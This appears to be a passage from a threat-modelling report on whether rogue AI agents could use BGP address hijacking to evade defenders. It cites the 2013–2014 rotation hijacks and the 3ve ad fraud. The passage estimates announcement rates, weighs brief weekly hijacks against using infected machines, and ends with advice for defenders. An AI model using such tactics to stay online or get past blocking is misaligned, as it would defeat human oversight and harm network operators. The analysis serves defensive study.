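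LACNIC's account of the July 2025 hijacks gives some support to both sides. The routes disappeared so quickly that they were difficult to trace. Yet about 40 minutes of announcements in total were enough for investigators to find that the AS involved had a history of similar events in four of the world's five registry regions. They also reconstructed part of the attacker's equipment, including a mail server and a web server.

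### What continuous presence would cost

A group of agents could try to stay online continuously by announcing one block after another. The long rotation of 2013 and 2014, which kept at least two blocks announced at any time, gives an idea of the effort. It used 2,562 blocks over about 395 days:

2,562 / 395 ≈ 6.5 new blocks a day

At 6.5 new blocks a day, the hijackers announced one every 3.7 hours on average. The average number of blocks in use equals the number of new blocks a day times the average number of days each one stays up. For two to be in use on average, each block therefore had to stay up for an average of 2 / 6.5 ≈ 0.31 days, or about 7.4 hours. The true average was probably somewhat longer, because the hijackers announced some blocks in groups of three or four.

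This table applies the same formula to shorter-lived routes, assuming that exactly two blocks are in use at all times for 395 days.

| Time each block stays up | New blocks a day | Blocks in 395 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 192 | 75,840 |
| 1 hour | 48 | 18,960 |
| 7.4 hours | 6.5 | about 2,560 |
| 20 hours | 2.4 | 948 |

Shorter-lived routes make each address harder to block in time, but they create more public records. With 15-minute routes, the group would make an announcement every seven and a half minutes on average. This would make it one of the most conspicuous sources of new routes on the internet, and any monitor for ASes announcing unfamiliar space would rank it near the top. In return, the group would have two small blocks of reachable addresses at a time, while a cheap hosting account provides a stable address.

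Idle address blocks are plentiful, so supply would not limit an AI agent. Labour might not either, since an agent would presumably be good at this kind of repetitive work.

An agent that accepts being offline most of the time would need far fewer announcements. One 15-minute announcement a week comes to 56 in the same 395 days. An investigator would have much less to connect, especially if the agent changed providers from time to time. But the agent could also make an ordinary outbound connection for 15 minutes a week, which would add nothing to the routing archives.

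### Hijacked addresses in the 3ve fraud

Criminals have also used stolen address space for advertising fraud. One such fraud, 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), ran until 2018. Its operators had programs visit fake web pages and charged advertisers for the views. Advertisers distrust large numbers of visits from one data centre, so the operators wanted each visit to seem to come from a different home or office.

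*The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), by Google and White Ops, two of the companies that investigated the ad fraud, describes three operations. One, 3ve.1, ran its programs on servers in a few data centres and sent their traffic through other addresses. Between 200,000 and 500,000 of these at a time came from BGP hijacks, and fewer than 5,000 belonged to infected computers. When advertisers blocked an address, the operators replaced it and the servers kept running.

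3ve.1 is the closest precedent for what an AI agent might want, because it separated the machines from the addresses. The programs stayed in one place while their traffic appeared to come from stolen addresses that could be discarded. The rotation of 2013 and 2014 used two /24s at a time, which contain 512 addresses, and 3ve.1 held roughly 400 to 1,000 times as many at any moment.

Government sources confirm only part of this account. *3ve*, a joint alert from the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, states that the fraud controlled over 1.7 million addresses in a ten-day sample through infected computers and BGP hijacking, but not how many came from each. *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, does not mention BGP. The charges it describes concern an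 older fraud, Methbot, which had leased more than 650,000 addresses, and the part of 3ve that ran on infected computers. The number of hijacked addresses therefore comes from Google and White Ops alone.

3ve is also an imperfect match for hit-and-run announcements. Google and White Ops do not say how long the individual routes lasted, and much of the network behind them was long-lived. The central AS had been online since 2013. It began announcing unused space from defunct ASes in March 2017, and a second AS with several upstream providers gradually replaced it from August. By the end of that year the operators were also impersonating ASes in active use, so that anyone who blocked all of an AS's addresses would also block legitimate users. The two companies wrote that automated identification was still possible.

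Hijacking address space was one of several methods 3ve's operators used. Their largest operation, 3ve.2, generated most of the outbound traffic, using about 700,000 infected computers and no hijacked space. The third, 3ve.3, sent its traffic through 15,000 to 20,000 addresses in other data centres. An agent that needs addresses with a clean reputation could also use infected computers or leased space, without making any BGP announcements itself.

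The fraud was vulnerable because the infected computers in 3ve.1 found their controllers through fixed domain names written into the malware. The FBI took over eight domains to disrupt that botnet. Although the fraud changed hundreds of thousands of outward-facing addresses, the infected computers still needed a stable way to reach their controllers.

### How much the technique could matter

The best argument for taking the possibility seriously is that an agent could need to hijack addresses less often than a spammer does. A spammer earns money by volume and has to hijack addresses repeatedly. An agent that computes offline might need only a few minutes of network access a week, so it would create fewer public records and draw fewer complaints. Those complaints might take a long time to have an effect, as with the Belgian provider's customer, whose hijacks continued for 16 months. Agents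 might also become good at tasks that limit human hijackers, such as dealing with many providers under different identities.

Fresh addresses would be most valuable if defenders were hunting a group of rogue agents. If the defenders listed every address the group was known to use, and websites and network operators blocked those addresses within an hour, announcing an idle block could give the agents some access until the list was next updated. METR expects rogue deployments to become more robust, which makes this situation worth considering, although its report does not discuss routing.

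The stronger argument is that brief announcements would help an agent little. An agent needs a machine and a willing provider before it can announce anything, and with those it can already send, receive and copy itself. The announcement adds addresses with a clean history, which help with sending unwanted traffic in bulk but not with most of what a rogue agent has to do. It also creates a permanent public record that points towards the provider. Signed route authorisations and filtering by large carriers limit how far such a route can spread.

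Even when defenders are blocking known addresses, hijacking is unlikely to be the easiest way to avoid the blocks. The group could use the connections of machines it has broken into, whose addresses belong to ordinary customers and which defenders are therefore reluctant to block. The agents in the experiment by Air and colleagues got a working address with every machine they took over, so a group that can do this repeatedly gains hardware and connectivity together. A group that cannot keep taking over machines will soon run short of computing power, whatever addresses it announces.

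An agent would therefore more plausibly use short-lived announcements occasionally, to send spam, commit advertising fraud or probe other networks, than rely on them to survive. A defender who sees one has good reason to ask the upstream provider what is connected to the line. A defender looking for rogue agents would do better to start with unexplained use of computing power, stolen credentials and unusual outbound connections, because an agent needs a machine to run on whether or not it has its own prefix.
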